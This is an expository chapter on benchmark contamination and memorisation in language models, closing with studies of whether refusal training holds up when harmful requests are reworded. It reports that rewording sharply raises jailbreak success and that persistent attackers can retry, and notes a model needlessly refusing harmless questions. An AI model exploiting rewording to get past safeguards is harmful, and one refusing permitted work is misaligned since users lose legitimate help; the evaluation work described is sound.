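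When the training data are secret, testers can check whether a model's output contains details of a test that should be impossible to guess. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on nine questions from each subject, 513 in all.

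The study began with a web search for each question and counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. A match shows that a question is public, but not that any particular model trained on it. The study also estimates that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points. But this figure comes from multiplying the reported accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04), so it isn't a measurement of the effect.

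Next, the researchers hid either a wrong answer option or a word in the question and asked each model to restore it. They counted a question as memorised if the model restored the exact word or at least half of the option. On average, this flagged 72.5% of questions. Reddy and Karmakar compare this rate with random guessing, but a model can often work out a missing word from context. Anyone who knows some geography can complete "The capital of ___ is Paris" without having read the exam. A fairer comparison would use newly written questions of the same kind, much as Cooper and colleagues compared training passages with unseen ones. Without that comparison, the 72.5% doesn't show how many questions the models had memorised. The models reproduced a wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is stronger evidence of memorisation, although some wrong options are also predictable.

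In the audit's final test, GPT-4o reworded 100 other questions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described the key subjects indirectly. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect versions. These drops suggest that some models relied on familiar wording, but the indirect versions also require an extra step of reasoning. GPT-4o was the only model to improve on both kinds of rewording, possibly because it had written them. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which looks like a scoring fault. The average drop on indirect versions is also given as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another. The audit is good evidence that many MMLU questions are public, but it doesn't establish how much memorisation raised the scores.

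The evidence of memorisation is much clearer for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-5 to question other models about each problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced specific details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number, which guessing can't explain.

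Such knowledge could help a model pass. In one problem, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced the parameter, and used it in its solution. The researchers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. A model with no memory of the project might solve such a problem correctly and still fail the tests.

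OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found rarer and less severe contamination. OpenAI later reported that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That rise alone doesn't show how much the models' programming improved, because contamination may have grown too.

### Changing the input slightly

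Another method looks for sudden drops in performance as the prompt is changed. If a model has memorised a passage, a small change may make its performance collapse, whereas a model that has learned a general skill should get worse gradually. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied this method to eight open models for programming, using 19 datasets. They paraphrased written instructions or renamed the variables in code, in five steps of increasing strength. A model's *sensitivity* to an item is the largest drop in its score from one step to the next. For example, if its scores were 0.90, 0.85, 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25, its sensitivity would be 0.55.

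Most models had sensitivities below 0.4 on most coding tests. StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that the researchers list among its training data. The method therefore detected a known case of contamination.

Sensitivity was low, however, for two datasets that researchers have long suspected of contamination. It was 0.2 to 0.4 for Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, and below 0.1 for CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their repairs. The models may have learned general patterns from this material. But Djiré and colleagues suggest that training on many copies of an item might also teach a model to tolerate small changes to it, so that a model could memorise the item and still have a low sensitivity. A model that gave the same answer to every question would have a sensitivity of zero. A high sensitivity isn't conclusive either, because a model may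 lack the knowledge to handle the changed version.

### Increasing memorisation on purpose

The studies of finished models can't fully separate memorisation from other differences between models. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, therefore trained sets of models that differed only in how strongly training encouraged memorisation. They used the loss

L = (1 − α) × L_standard + α × L_sharp.

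L_standard is the usual loss for predicting the next token. L_sharp is the same loss computed after dividing the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by 0.1, which makes its predictions more extreme. Raising α from 0 to 1 pushes the model more strongly towards confident predictions of its training text, especially text that appears repeatedly.

The researchers tested six language models, with 82 million to 27 billion parameters, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark, they added 50 questions with their answers to the training data and held out 950. Accuracy on the 50 seen questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The fitted increase from α = 0 to α = 1 ranged from about 3 to 38 percentage points. Accuracy on the unseen questions barely changed; the smallest model, for example, scored 43.6% on the unseen questions of one benchmark at α = 0 and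 43.1% at α = 1.

The largest model's average score on seen questions rose by about 21 points. If 5% of a benchmark's questions had leaked, the model's total score would rise by only about 1 point, but if half had leaked, it would rise by about 10 points. The model would be no better at new questions in either case.

Spiesberger and colleagues did find gains on unseen questions, but they trained on half of each benchmark and included worked solutions. Zhang and Emami added only a few questions with short answers, and their models trained on those questions even at α = 0. Their experiment therefore isolates the effect of extra pressure to memorise, not the whole effect of contamination. The models they used are also older than those in commercial use, and most are much smaller.

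### Freshly written questions

Instead of searching for contamination, testers can write new questions that resemble the old ones. GSM1k, from 2024, did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little drop. GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, changed the names and numbers in such problems or added irrelevant statements. According to a summary by Angulo and colleagues, models with high scores often failed on the altered versions.

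Current models handle such changes much better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. The variants differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how often it would get all of 16 answers right, four for each variant in a group. On questions about mathematics and following procedures, the five best models would do so for 92.5% to 98.3% of groups.

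Results across the whole exam were less consistent. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was higher because wrong answers were concentrated in a few questions.

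Memorisation probably explains only a small part of the drop. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions had been collected, though a model could still be misled by its memory of an older question. A language model classified the wrong answers from all 18 models. In 8% of these answers, the tested model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle with a key condition changed. If the same share applied to the best five models, memorisation would explain about 1 of the 14 points they lost. This is a rough estimate, because it applies a share of individual wrong answers to a score for whole groups.

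Memorised text is an unlikely cause of most of the other errors. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Longer reasoning also helped much less with pictures. For example, it raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on groups of questions about mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual groups. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the group score came from questions that a model could answer but not reliably, getting them right on some tries and wrong on others.

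The exam probably overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. But it still shows that scoring a model on one try per question can miss inconsistency, even when the questions are new.

### What memorisation cannot explain

Language models can do more than repeat their training data. Kelly and colleagues cite two mathematical advances from 2026 to which AI contributed: a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Nobody had solved these problems before, so no training set could have contained the answers. The models may have drawn on memorised theorems and methods, but they had to combine them in new ways.

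These results show that models can generalise very well, but a safety assessor needs to know whether a particular behaviour is reliable. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject failed attempts, so a model only needs to succeed once. If it has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent try, 300 tries give it a 95% chance of finding at least one. A model that advises on drug doses has no such checker, and a patient may act on its first answer.

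### Does safety training generalise to new wording?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, partly by giving them examples of such requests with suitable replies. A model might learn what makes a request harmful, or to recognise the kinds of wording in the examples. Researchers publish many of the prompts they use to test refusals, and these can enter later training data. A model could then pass a published safety test and still comply with the same requests when they are reworded.

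The clearest comparison is of *safety filters*, separate models that block harmful requests before the main model answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares their accuracy on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy, scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. Chance alone would normally shift a score on 145 prompts by no more than about 8 points. The researchers suspect the filter had overfitted to published prompts. But the new prompts were also less explicit, so they may have been harder even for a filter that had never trained on the published ones.

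In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for 14 language models. They rewrote the prompts in a safety benchmark from 2024 and scored each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. In English, the average score was 0.06 lower with the rewritten prompts.

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
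| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The drops for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 would be expected if those models had learned to refuse familiar prompts. But the researchers also tried to make the new prompts more realistic and altered half of them to make refusal less likely, so the scores may have dropped only because the new prompts were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored perfectly, but a moderation system blocked every prompt before it reached them, so their scores don't measure how well the models' own refusals generalise. The user's request is still blocked, and the moderation system plays the same role as the monitor in a car, but deciding whether a request is harmful is much harder than measuring the gap to an obstacle.

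The same study translated its prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, which changes all the words but should preserve the meaning. Of the 12 models whose own replies could be judged, seven scored lower across all four languages than in English alone, two scored the same and three scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Weaker command of the other languages could explain some of these drops.

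Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect from rewording in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. Across 31 frontier models, harmful requests succeeded 3.84% of the time in their original wording and 55.75% of the time once reworded. The researchers conclude that current safety training generalises poorly. With a difference this large, a low failure rate on standard prompts is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same requests when they are worded differently. The difference doesn't show that memorisation is the cause, because the models may instead rely on a shortcut, such as treating only certain styles of request as dangerous.

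### A behaviour specification as a requirement

Some developers write documents that describe how their models should behave. Such a specification is similar to a requirement in the V model. If it says that a model must not help anyone make a biological weapon, a reviewer can trace this rule to a hazard, criticise it before training, and test whether the model follows it.

A rule against giving "harmful" help is much less exact than the braking requirement, though. Like "identify pedestrians", it leaves some cases open. For example, a person who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may want to avoid an accident or cause one.

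As with a pedestrian detector, developers can trace each rule to training examples and tests, but not to a part of the network. To change a rule, they have to retrain the model or change its instructions, and either can affect answers to unrelated requests.

Unlike camera networks, language models can read the specification, so developers can ask one model to judge thousands of another's answers against it, which is much cheaper than employing people. But the judge is also a learned component, so developers need evidence that its judgements remain accurate on unfamiliar wording.

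A good specification also has to say when the model should help. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. Models do sometimes refuse unnecessarily, as Claude Opus 5.5 did 1.6% of the time in Humanity's First Exam, where all the questions are harmless. A safety test therefore needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as well as several wordings of each.

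Angulo and colleagues' procedure for distributional contamination could help testers check whether results depend on a request's wording. Testers would decide in advance how to vary each request without changing its meaning, then report results for the original and altered versions separately. If they tried 300 independent new wordings and the model refused every time, the 3/n rule would give a failure rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

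That limit applies only to requests worded in the same ways as the test. It is also a poor guide to the risk from someone determined to get a harmful answer, because that person can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a person who learns from each refusal could do better.
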